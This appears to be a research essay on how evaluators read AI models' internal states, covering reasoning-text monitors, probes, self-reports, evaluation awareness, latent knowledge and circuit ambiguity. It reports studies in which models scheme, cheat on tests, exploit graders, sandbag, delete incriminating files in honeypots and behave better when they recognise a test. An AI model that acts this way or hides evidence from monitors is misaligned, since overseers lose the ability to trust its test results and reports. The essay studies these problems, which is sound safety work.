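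The researchers also ablated the ten most active lens directions at each token. On a standard set of mathematics word problems, this hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately. They suggest that writing lets the model record in text what it would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

A model working through a long proof has to write down intermediate results, but it could decide to please the user in a few steps without writing down that motive. Reasoning text is therefore likely to be more informative about goals that require planning than about quick judgments and habits.

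OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three ways of testing a monitor against known answers:

- OpenAI changes something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether this influenced the answer.
- The model solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, such as one that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took.
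- A grader establishes some property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

The hint test depends on whether a particular answer would have been different without the hint. Nobody can observe this directly, so OpenAI estimates it from how answers change over many runs, and leaves out results where fewer than 10% of cases show a detectable effect.

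OpenAI summarizes the results with a score called g-mean². In its basic form, this is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores zero. But the score doesn't depend on how rare the real cases are, so the deception probe in the earlier example would score 0.94 even though only 9% of its alarms were correct.

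### The decrease in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

On these tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text gave monitors less information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less. Astra's texts often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly empty than Sol's. Astra also scored lower at most text lengths, though the gap narrowed as the texts got longer.

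Length did not fully explain the difference, because Astra's reasoning was still less revealing than the other model's at equal length in two sets of tests, one about destructive actions and one about health questions involving a patient's opinion. OpenAI's change to the situation altered Astra's answers overall, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification for each answer.

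A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this improvement was real because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. Other differences came from mistakes by the monitor, or from disagreements between the monitor and the grader over what counted as asking for permission. A monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

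Astra can also do many more tasks without any reasoning text. OpenAI cites British government tests suggesting that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. This is consistent with the shorter texts, since a model that can do more in its activations needs to write less. If so, the problem could get worse as models become more capable, even if no one trains them to conceal anything.

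OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that most of its evidence about models escaping detection comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to do so, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. This caveat is reasonable for deliberate concealment, but the shorter and less informative texts also appeared in tests without such an instruction. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought, and it is investigating ways to monitor activations.

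### Asking a model about a planted concept

Asking a model about its internal state is the easiest way to read that state, but a fluent answer may have little to do with it. A model has learned from many human descriptions of thinking, and developers train it to talk about itself in particular ways. One group of models that Karvonen and colleagues studied had been trained to adapt their answers to the user's gender while falsely denying that they knew it.

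Two 2025 studies cited by Karvonen and colleagues also give reason to expect some self-reports to be informative. Li and others found that models explained their own computations better than a different model could. Lindsey found that language models can sometimes tell when someone is steering them and describe the concept involved.

To plant a concept, researchers first need a direction that represents it. They can ask the model to "Tell me about lightning", save the activations just before it replies, and subtract the average activations for many other concepts. They then add this direction to the activations while the model reads a question about whether it notices an unusual thought. Since the researchers chose the concept, they know the right answer. They also need control runs with nothing planted to measure how often the model claims to notice something anyway.

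In a version of this experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have planted a thought in its activations. When they planted one of 100 concepts using a lens direction, the model correctly named it in most trials.

Lens directions are defined as those that make a model more likely to say a certain word, so the model might have said "lightning" without noticing the planted concept. The researchers found that the concept made the model say "lightning" only when it was describing the thought, not earlier in its reply. That rules out a constant push towards the word, but the model could still have just named whichever concept was most active when its description called for one.

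The result without a planted concept is consistent with either explanation. When the researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant", which was also prominent in the lens while the model read the question. The researchers take this as a sign that the model draws on the contents of the lens when it answers. A sceptic could reply that the model had no planted thought but still named one when the opening of its reply required it to.

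Naming a planted concept and noticing that there is one are separate abilities. Suppose a model says that it notices something in 60% of trials with a planted concept and 50% of trials without one. Its "yes" is only 1.2 times as likely when a concept is present, which is very weak evidence. A model that says "yes" in 20% of planted trials and 1% of controls misses most planted concepts, but its "yes" is 20 times as likely when one is present. A detection rate without a false-alarm rate therefore doesn't show how strongly a model's "yes" indicates a planted concept.

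A simpler experiment tested whether a model's reports follow changes in its internal state. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model said "Soccer", the lens showed "Soccer", and when the researchers swapped this for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby". Such swaps brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers then repeated the test with directions found by asking the model about each item. Swapping only the part of those directions made up of lens directions succeeded 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder succeeded only 5% of the time, although the remainder accounted for more than 90% of the directions' variance. A model may therefore be able to report only a small part of its internal state.

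Success with planted concepts also doesn't guarantee success with states that arise naturally. The researchers added each concept at every token of the user's message and tried a range of strengths, so the planted signal may be much stronger or simpler than a natural one. These experiments don't address whether a model feels anything when it makes such a report. Mahran argues that if a model is trying to deceive the evaluator, asking it about its abilities adds nothing to testing them, because it can say whatever a weaker model would say.

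### Known answers and shared errors

Activations, reasoning text and self-reports each have their own source of cases in which the model's internal state is already known, but these cases differ from the ones evaluators most want to read.

| Readout | Cases with known answers | How those cases may differ from real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Statements or situations that people have labelled | People can label only clear cases, and other properties may coincide with the label |
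| Activation oracle | Secrets or facts that researchers trained into a model | Narrow training may leave simpler traces than a model's normal training does |
| Monitor of reasoning text | Hints, forced solution steps and graded outputs | A grader may be wrong, and motives are harder to label than actions |
| Self-report | Concepts that researchers planted | Planted concepts may be unusually strong, and training can change what a model says about itself |

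Reasoning text probably has the best ground truth for questions about actions, because a grader can often check whether a model cheated. Planted concepts have the most precise ground truth for what a model represents internally, because researchers choose both the concept and when to add it. None of the four has ground truth nearly as good for a model's reasons for acting.

Combining readouts helps only if they make different mistakes, as with the microscopes that Hacking describes. In the deception example, 9% of the runs the probe flagged were deceptive. Suppose the evaluator adds a second readout that also catches 95% of deceptive runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others, and she investigates a run only when both readouts flag it.

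| How the second readout's errors relate to the first's | Share of joint alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| Independent | 90% |
| It repeats half of the first's false alarms | 15% |
| It gives the same reading every time | 9% |

Even moderate overlap between two methods removes most of the benefit of combining them. Two probes trained on the same labels are likely to overlap a great deal. The Jacobian lens and self-reports may agree partly because the lens is designed to find what a model is disposed to say. Reasoning text and self-reports use different questions, but training that changes how a model describes itself could distort both.

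A probe and a reasoning-text monitor use different kinds of data, so their errors are more likely to be independent. But if researchers label runs "deceptive" based on the reasoning text and train the probe on those labels, the probe can also miss deception that the text omits.

An evaluator can measure how often two readouts raise false alarms together by running both on cases where the state is known to be absent. If each has a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, both should fire on about 1 in 10,000 of these runs. If she saw no joint alarms in 30,000 runs, she could be 95% confident that the true joint rate was below 1 in 10,000. For planted concepts, she can produce that many runs without the state by planting nothing. For a state that arises on its own, she would first need another way to tell which runs lacked it.

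## Evaluation awareness as a hidden influence on test results

A model can recognise that it is being tested without anyone deliberately causing it to, and this can raise or lower its published scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of how well models find obscure information on the web, and decrypted its answers. This can raise a model's score even if it has no skill at searching. In safety tests, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because it recognises the test, or badly because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

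Evaluation awareness covers three things that need separate measurements. A model's output may state that it is being tested, its activations may represent this without any mention in the output, and its behavior may change because of it. Mentioning the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for that change in behavior.

### Counting what models say

Evaluators measure how often a model's output mentions a test by having a grader, usually another language model, read and mark each transcript. They then report the share of transcripts that contain such a mention.

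Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a study with OpenAI of scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. Evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In their summary of the paper, the researchers compare this figure with how often two other models mentioned tests, so it is most likely the share of test runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested. The share of tests the model recognised could be higher, and the share in which recognition changed its behaviour could be higher or lower.

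The two other models were o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. OpenAI reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Mentions of tests rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The researchers think awareness of being tested probably caused part of the improvement.

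If both rates come from comparable runs, stated awareness can explain at most 4.5 of the 12.6 points by which covert actions fell, even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly every time it mentioned a test. Unstated awareness could explain more, and the counts put no limit on its effect.

The researchers also edited the models' reasoning. Adding or removing remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" changed how often the models took covert actions, so what a model writes about tests can affect what it does next.

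The number of comments a model makes about being evaluated can rise because its phrasing has changed. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of these comments than Opus 4.6. According to the online notes *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals and a new way of wording them than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests.

Models' reasoning also sometimes describes real use as a test. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' reasoning in a test of whether they respect warnings with their reasoning in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Such a remark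 is therefore between 2.4 and 18 times as likely in a test as in real use.

Some American models can tell when someone is evaluating them. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Looking for awareness that a model doesn't mention

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that probes can reliably distinguish a model's activations on test prompts from those on ordinary prompts, and that models may easily identify existing deception tests as artificial. However, the probes might be detecting exam-style formatting.

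*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared models' internal representations of being tested with what the models said. The two matched only partly, and how closely they matched varied a lot between models, layers and types of readout. Across successive versions of Olmo, awareness was present before fine-tuning, grew during supervised fine-tuning and then remained stable.

To measure evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure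 the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

The complaint seems fair. The score combines whether a model represents a situation as a test with whether it acts on that, and a judge has to infer the connection. The judge might give a 7 to a model that recognised a test and refused to delete some files, even if it would have refused anyway. So nobody can use the 43% to correct another score. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of tests more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

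### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic measured how evaluation awareness affected an earlier model's behaviour by changing the model's activations. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 14 directions in the activations that researchers suspected of supporting this awareness. Ten were features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into simpler components. The researchers made the other four by subtracting one set of activations from another. For example, they subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from these directions at every token.

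The main test used 100 invented scenarios called honeypots, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it said it was in a test. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it say so less often, and suppressing some also made it misbehave. As a control, the researchers steered along ten random features at the same strength as the chosen features. This reduced mentions of tests less and produced no misbehaviour.

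| Test | Sonnet 4.5 says it is in a test | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Even with awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concludes that awareness explains part of the newer model's good behaviour, and that training also improved it in other ways. Suppression had a stronger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which stopped mentioning tests altogether when almost any of the directions was suppressed and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4.

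In one honeypot, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files without ever mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction for "testing", the model deleted them. This suggests that unstated awareness contributed to the refusal, though the evidence is only one transcript.

Anthropic also amplified awareness, using a method that exaggerates the differences between a new model and an old one. Each model gives every possible next token a raw score, and the method combines them:

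amplified score = new + α(new − old)

If the new model gives a word a score of 3 and the old model gives it 1, setting α to 1 raises the score to 5. When the researchers amplified the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4, the resulting model mentioned tests more frequently, and often earlier in its reply. It also became blunter with users, because the method exaggerates every difference between the two models. This makes amplification less useful than suppression for isolating the effect of awareness.

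### Estimating the effect

The suppression experiment gives a causal estimate in three steps, all with the same prompts:

1. Run the model with the representation intact and record how often it misbehaves.
2. Suppress the representation and record the rate again.
3. Steer by the same amount along random directions and record that rate too.

The change from step 1 to step 2 is the total effect of the steering. Step 3 shows how much misbehaviour any push of that size would cause, so the estimated effect of awareness is

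effect = rate with awareness suppressed − rate with random steering

For the direction with the largest effect on the honeypots, the difference is about 9 percentage points (9% versus 0%). This estimates how much more often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in these 100 scenarios without that representation, not how often it misbehaves in real use, where such temptations are probably much rarer.

With 9 cases in 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 16%. The estimate is probably a little high, because it is the largest of 14 results and the researchers adjusted the steering strength to make its effects as visible as possible without making the model incoherent.

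The random control can miss some side effects of steering, because steering along a meaningful direction may do more damage than equally strong steering along an irrelevant one. Anthropic notes that the model deleted the files without reasoning aloud about the deletion, so the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning. The control also matched the strength of only the ten features, because the researchers did not standardise the four directions they made by subtraction.

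A direction might also mix awareness with ethics, so that suppressing it weakens both. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. In a separate set of audits, the steered model used forbidden data while writing that this violated the policy, so it still recognised the rule, at least in those audits. But steering away from "fake or suspicious content" might make a model more credulous than it is in ordinary use. Its behaviour would then be a poor guide to how it acts when it simply doesn't suspect a test.

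Incomplete suppression has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too low. A model may represent the test in several places, just as Sonnet 4.5 continued to write Spanish after researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. If the evaluator knew how often the model was aware before and after steering, she could correct for this:

effect of awareness where it is present = change in misbehaviour / fall in the share of aware runs

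Suppose steering cuts the share of aware runs from 90% to 30% and raises misbehaviour by 9 points. The effect in the runs where steering removed awareness is then 9/0.6, or 15 points. If awareness fell only to 70%, the same rise would imply an effect of 9/0.2, or 45 points. This is an instrumental variable estimate, and it is valid only if steering affects misbehaviour solely through awareness. Awareness also has to be measured by something other than the model's remarks about tests, because steering may stop the remarks while the model still recognises the test.

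A direction that detects evaluation awareness well may be poor for changing behaviour. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, steering along the probe directions had little effect on sandbagging, while steering with sparse autoencoder features recovered some of the hidden capability.

### When a test makes models look worse

Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it was aware of the test. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, however, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae.

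A model's guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for an attack. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones, and that six models is a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. So the test was useful for comparing models even though it understated how well they behaved.

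A simpler way to change a model's awareness is to tell it about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that added one line to tell models that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This method avoids any damage from steering, but the line may also hint at what the tester wants.

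Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task that was not a honeypot, and overall it seemed to lie and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The findings come from a couple of days' work, and the author calls them very tentative. If they hold up, a developer who compared the two models only on honeypots would greatly overestimate the improvement.

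### Raw scores, corrected scores and ranges

Evaluators can always report a raw score, such as Sonnet 4.5 misbehaving in 0 of 100 honeypots, because it is accurate whether or not the model represented the honeypots as tests. The score is misleading only if someone presents it as the rate of misbehavior to expect in situations the model represents as real.

A corrected score replaces the 0% with an estimate such as 9%. To justify it, the evaluator needs to know how completely her method removes awareness and what else it changes. She could calibrate the method on models whose response to tests she already knows. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently in evaluations, which could provide such cases. If steering restored the behaviour these models show outside tests, she would have better grounds for correcting a score, although such models, like purpose-built sandbaggers,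 may be easier to steer than models that weren't trained to behave this way. She also needs to know whether to correct the score up or down. Someone who assumed that models always look better in tests than they are would have adjusted the scores of OpenAI's six models the wrong way.

A range requires fewer assumptions. Let a be the share of runs in which the model is aware of the test, and m the share in which it is unaware and misbehaves. Without awareness, the model might have misbehaved in all of the aware runs or in none of them, so its rate of misbehaviour would lie between

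m and m + a

If Sonnet 4.5 always said when it was aware of being tested, the range for the model would be 0% to 10% on the financial crimes test, 0% to over 80% on the honeypots, and 0% to 100% on the sabotage test. Unstated awareness and sampling error would both widen the first two ranges.

A range of 0% to 100% is correct for the sabotage test, because the test alone puts no limit on how the model would behave if it believed the scenarios were real. If steering removed the awareness and did little else, the suppression experiment narrows the range on the honeypots to roughly 0% to 16%. Publishing the raw score, the measured awareness and the range under each assumption would let readers decide how much to rely on the steering. A single corrected figure seems premature until someone calibrates the method. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*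 reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, so the measured awareness may be too low.

### Unstated awareness when behaviour stays the same

People disagree about whether unstated awareness undermines a test if the model behaves the same anyway. On one view it doesn't, because the purpose of the test is to predict behaviour. The ideal is a model that acts the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude similarly say that Claude may flag a suspected test but should behave as if the consequences may be real. Consistent behaviour is also a more practical goal than keeping models from noticing tests, since each generation gets better at spotting artificial details.

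The opposing view is that an evaluator who sees only good behaviour doesn't know whether the model would have behaved the same way if it had believed the situation was real. Suppose one model always behaves well, and another misbehaves in 10% of situations that it believes are real but never in a test that it recognises. If the second model recognises none of 50 tests, it has about a 0.5% chance of a perfect record, so a perfect record favours the first model by about 194 to 1. If it recognises 40 of the 50, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1. If it recognises all 50, the ratio is 1 to 1, so a perfect record provides no evidence about which model the evaluator has. These ratios don't depend on whether the model says anything about the tests.

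Much of the disagreement arises because "behaves the same" can mean two things. If someone has compared the model's behaviour with and without awareness and found no difference, unstated awareness has little effect on that test's result. If the model has only behaved well throughout, the evaluator still needs to make that comparison. A result from one test also may not hold for another. Suppressing awareness in Sonnet 4.5 made no difference on the financial crimes test but produced misbehaviour on the honeypots. Anthropic says that even a perfect understanding of a model in contrived tests is unlikely to justify confidence about how it will act in the real world.

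## Quantities with no reliable readout

Researchers have some ways to detect and change evaluation awareness, but nobody has a very reliable readout of other hidden quantities. The reason varies by quantity and determines whether more work would help.

### Why a readout may be missing

Sometimes the evaluator lacks access. Suppose a company lets an outside tester send questions to its model but returns only the final answers, and the tester wants to know whether the model's activations represented a test during question 7. If the answer would have been the same either way, she has no evidence about this, though the company could help by sharing the activations. Lack of access doesn't always prevent inference. Neptune is too faint to see with the naked eye, but astronomers calculated its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846, about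 one degree from that position, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues recount in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

An evaluator can also have plenty of readings and no way to calibrate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes how the potter Josiah Wedgwood tried to measure the heat of his kilns, which were hot enough to vaporise mercury and melt glass. He noticed that clay shrinks at very high temperatures and built a scale on the assumption that the shrinkage is proportional to the temperature. He couldn't check this because no trustworthy thermometer worked in that range. When he later converted his scale to Fahrenheit, he got 21,877 degrees for one furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, so its melting point couldn't be four and a half times red heat, as Wedgwood's figures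 implied. Crude knowledge of how metals melt was enough to show that the scale was wrong, but the right temperatures couldn't be worked out from it.

In other cases, several values fit all the data that anyone could collect. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach imagined an undetectable force that distorts the lengths of all objects equally as they move. If the force doubled the length of a one-metre rod, it would also double the length of the ruler, and the rod would still measure one metre.

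Finally, people may disagree about whether there is a fact to measure. Before Einstein, physicists assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't. Einstein proposed checking whether light from the two events arrives together at the midpoint between them. Observers moving relative to one another get different answers, and a more accurate clock would not show that one of them is right.

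### Knowledge that the evaluator can't check

A capable model may contain information about the world that its developers don't have. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is to train an AI system so that its answers match its internal representation of the world, even on matters its developers can't check. Friedl and colleagues formally defined the problem in June 2026 and proved that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee a solution.

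The main example is a model that answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which the developers also see. They can check an answer about the reported temperature, but no instrument records whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the model may be able to infer it, but the developers can't directly reward the model for being right about it.

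Let Y be the sunshine and D the model's answer. The two properties that developers might want are:

- **Truthfulness:** the answer D = y is truthful if Y really is y.
- **Honesty:** the answer D = y is honest if no other value of Y is more probable according to the model's own picture of the world, given what it has observed.

A football referee can be honest without being truthful. Suppose his linesmen are right 99% of the time and he follows one of their wrong calls. He has said what he believed, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes, so he overrules an accurate call. He is honest too, but his error comes from his own mistaken beliefs.

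These errors disappear if a system has enough information and a good enough picture of the world. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable system's honest answers are exactly its true ones. Developers might therefore hope to teach honesty by rewarding true answers.

To see how this can fail, suppose the developers call hot, dry days sunny and all other days dull. This rule happens to be right for every report used in training. The model has also learned to recognise thick cloud from small signs that the developers overlook in the measurements.

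| Report | Was the sun shining? | Developers' judgement | Honest model | Model that predicts the developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: hot and dry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Training: cold and wet | no | no | no | no |
| After training: hot, dry and cloudy | no | yes | no | yes |

The training feedback is perfect, and both models get full marks. Their answers are equally probable on every training report, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and more reports of the same kind would not change it. They differ only on the cloudy day, when the developers would mark the honest answer wrong. Friedl and colleagues call the second model an evaluation simulator.

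The outcome is worse if the developers make mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict. If they had marked hot, cloudy days as sunny, the model would have gotten the highest reward by calling those days sunny too, and every system that did as well as possible in training would have been an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do less harm because the model can't learn to reproduce them.

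For perfect feedback, the impossibility theorem requires that the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, and that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning systems that behave optimally under all the training conditions. A strategy is indifferent between two such systems if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. A system that says what is true and one that says what the evaluator will say behave the same way throughout training, so a strategy that could produce any optimal system could produce the one that simulates the evaluator.

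The theorem shows that training may produce a simulator, not that it probably will. It covers only indifferent strategies, although the paper's abstract rules out certainty for any strategy whose feedback depends only on behaviour. Training might favour the honest model if predicting the developers takes more computation than predicting the weather, but the developers' rule could equally be easier to learn. The theorem would not apply to developers who knew that their training favoured honest models, but nobody knows this about large language models.

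Economists and statisticians have ways to reward honest reports, but they depend on checking the report against an outcome or attaching consequences to it. A scoring rule can reward a weather forecaster for stating her real probability of rain, provided that someone later records whether it rained. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, because they may have to buy it. These methods don't solve the problem for developers, who want a system to answer honestly even when no outcome will ever be observed and no reward depends on the answer.

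The theorem does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals. The honest model has to compute whether the sun was shining, while the simulator has to predict what the developers will think. If a readout could distinguish these computations, developers could use it as feedback, and training would no longer favor both models equally. Friedl and colleagues leave this to future work.

Such a readout would need calibration. Researchers could train a probe on reports for which they know the actual sunshine, but if the developers are right about all of those reports, the probe may learn to detect the developers' opinion instead of the weather. To tell which it has learned, researchers who have sunshine records could play the part of developers who don't, then check whether the probe matches the records on days when the simple rule is wrong. This would calibrate the probe for that gap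 in knowledge, but using it on questions that nobody can answer would still require assuming that the model represents those questions in the same way.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers represent the world with the same variables. If none of the model's variables corresponds to sunshine, it's unclear what an honest answer about sunshine would be, and a better probe wouldn't help.

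### Hidden values that outputs leave open

Two very small networks show how internal quantities can differ when behaviour doesn't. ReLU is a standard operation that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. The networks are

f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x)

g(x) = 1.5 · ReLU(4x)

The networks 3 · ReLU(2x) and 1.5 · ReLU(4x) compute the same function, giving 6x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. But when x = 1, the hidden unit's value is 2 in the first network and 4 in the second. For any positive number k, the network (3/k) · ReLU(2kx) also gives the same outputs. Someone who sees only the outputs can work out that the two weights multiply to 6, but the hidden unit's value at x = 1 could be any positive number.

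A developer who has the weights can read the hidden unit exactly, but the raw number means little without the rest of the network. An alarm set to go off above 3 would sound only for the second network, though both networks do the same thing. Adding 1 to the hidden unit raises the output by 3 in the first network and by 1.5 in the second, but doubling the unit doubles the output in both. So proportional changes in the unit are comparable between the two networks, but the size of its activation isn't.

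*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) examines how far output probabilities determine representations in a class of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. Under an assumption about the models, two that give exactly the same probabilities must have representations that differ only by an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a change of scale. If a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones in one model, some linear probe can therefore do so in the other, though distances and angles between activations may differ. The result requires an exact match, and the paper gives an example of two models with nearly the same output probabilities and very different representations.

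Philosophers of physics have a similar dispute about velocity. Newton believed that objects have an absolute velocity, which is their velocity relative to space itself. But if every object in the universe were moving 100 metres per second faster in the same direction, the distances between them and the readings on every instrument would be the same. Most philosophers conclude that nobody could measure absolute velocity. Ben Middleton and Sebastián Murgueitio Ramírez argued in 2021 that it is measurable, and Caspar Jacobs replied that it isn't.

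Part of the difficulty is deciding what measurement requires. A radar gun that happened to be at rest in absolute space would show every object's absolute velocity correctly. But its user could not tell whether the gun was at rest or moving, so an object's absolute velocity would affect the reading without giving her evidence of its value.

The comparison fits an evaluator who sees only a network's outputs. It fits a developer less well, because she can inspect the hidden unit, while nobody can look at space to measure how fast things move through it.

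### Several explanations of one network

Even with access to every weight and activation, researchers may not be able to tell which explanation of a network is right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1. These explanations attribute different hidden quantities to the network.

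The network had two hidden layers of three units each. A search for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, found 85. A second search found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit to label the units as logic gates consistent with the activations.

Researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where changing the activations had the same effect on the output as changing the algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Interventions of this kind usually provide strong evidence about what a network represents, but these results didn't favour either algorithm.

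The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare components, but the decrease levelled off after four tasks.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, since the same algorithm in a slightly different set of neurons can count as a separate explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) therefore calls non-uniqueness "strong" only when two circuits both preserve a model's performance but share few connections.

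One reply, which Méloux and colleagues consider, is that a good explanation doesn't have to be the only one. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Any explanation that lets engineers predict or control a network may be good enough for that purpose. The reply works less well for an evaluator who wants to know whether the model represents a test, because one explanation may include that representation and another may leave it out.

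Another reply, defended in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), is that explanations depend on a chosen level of detail, so some ambiguity is unavoidable. If two interpretations counted as equivalent whenever they matched at some level of detail, any two models with the same outputs would have equivalent interpretations, and comparing them would reveal nothing about the models' internals. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives a related result about the maps researchers use to match activations to the steps of an algorithm. If the maps can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. Researchers therefore have to restrict the maps and justify the restriction by something other than the match itself.

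Circuits that look different may also do the same job. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) cites work by Bayat Makou and colleagues, who varied the inputs within a task and found that different circuits implemented the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) mentions growing evidence that models reuse parts across tasks. For example, Gemma 2B uses much the same circuit for subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish.

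Mahale tested how much the ambiguity would matter to a regulator. GPT-2 small had to finish sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale searched for the responsible circuit under 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published methods, and turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU AI Act. Of these combinations, 7,561 led to a statement, and two of those chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

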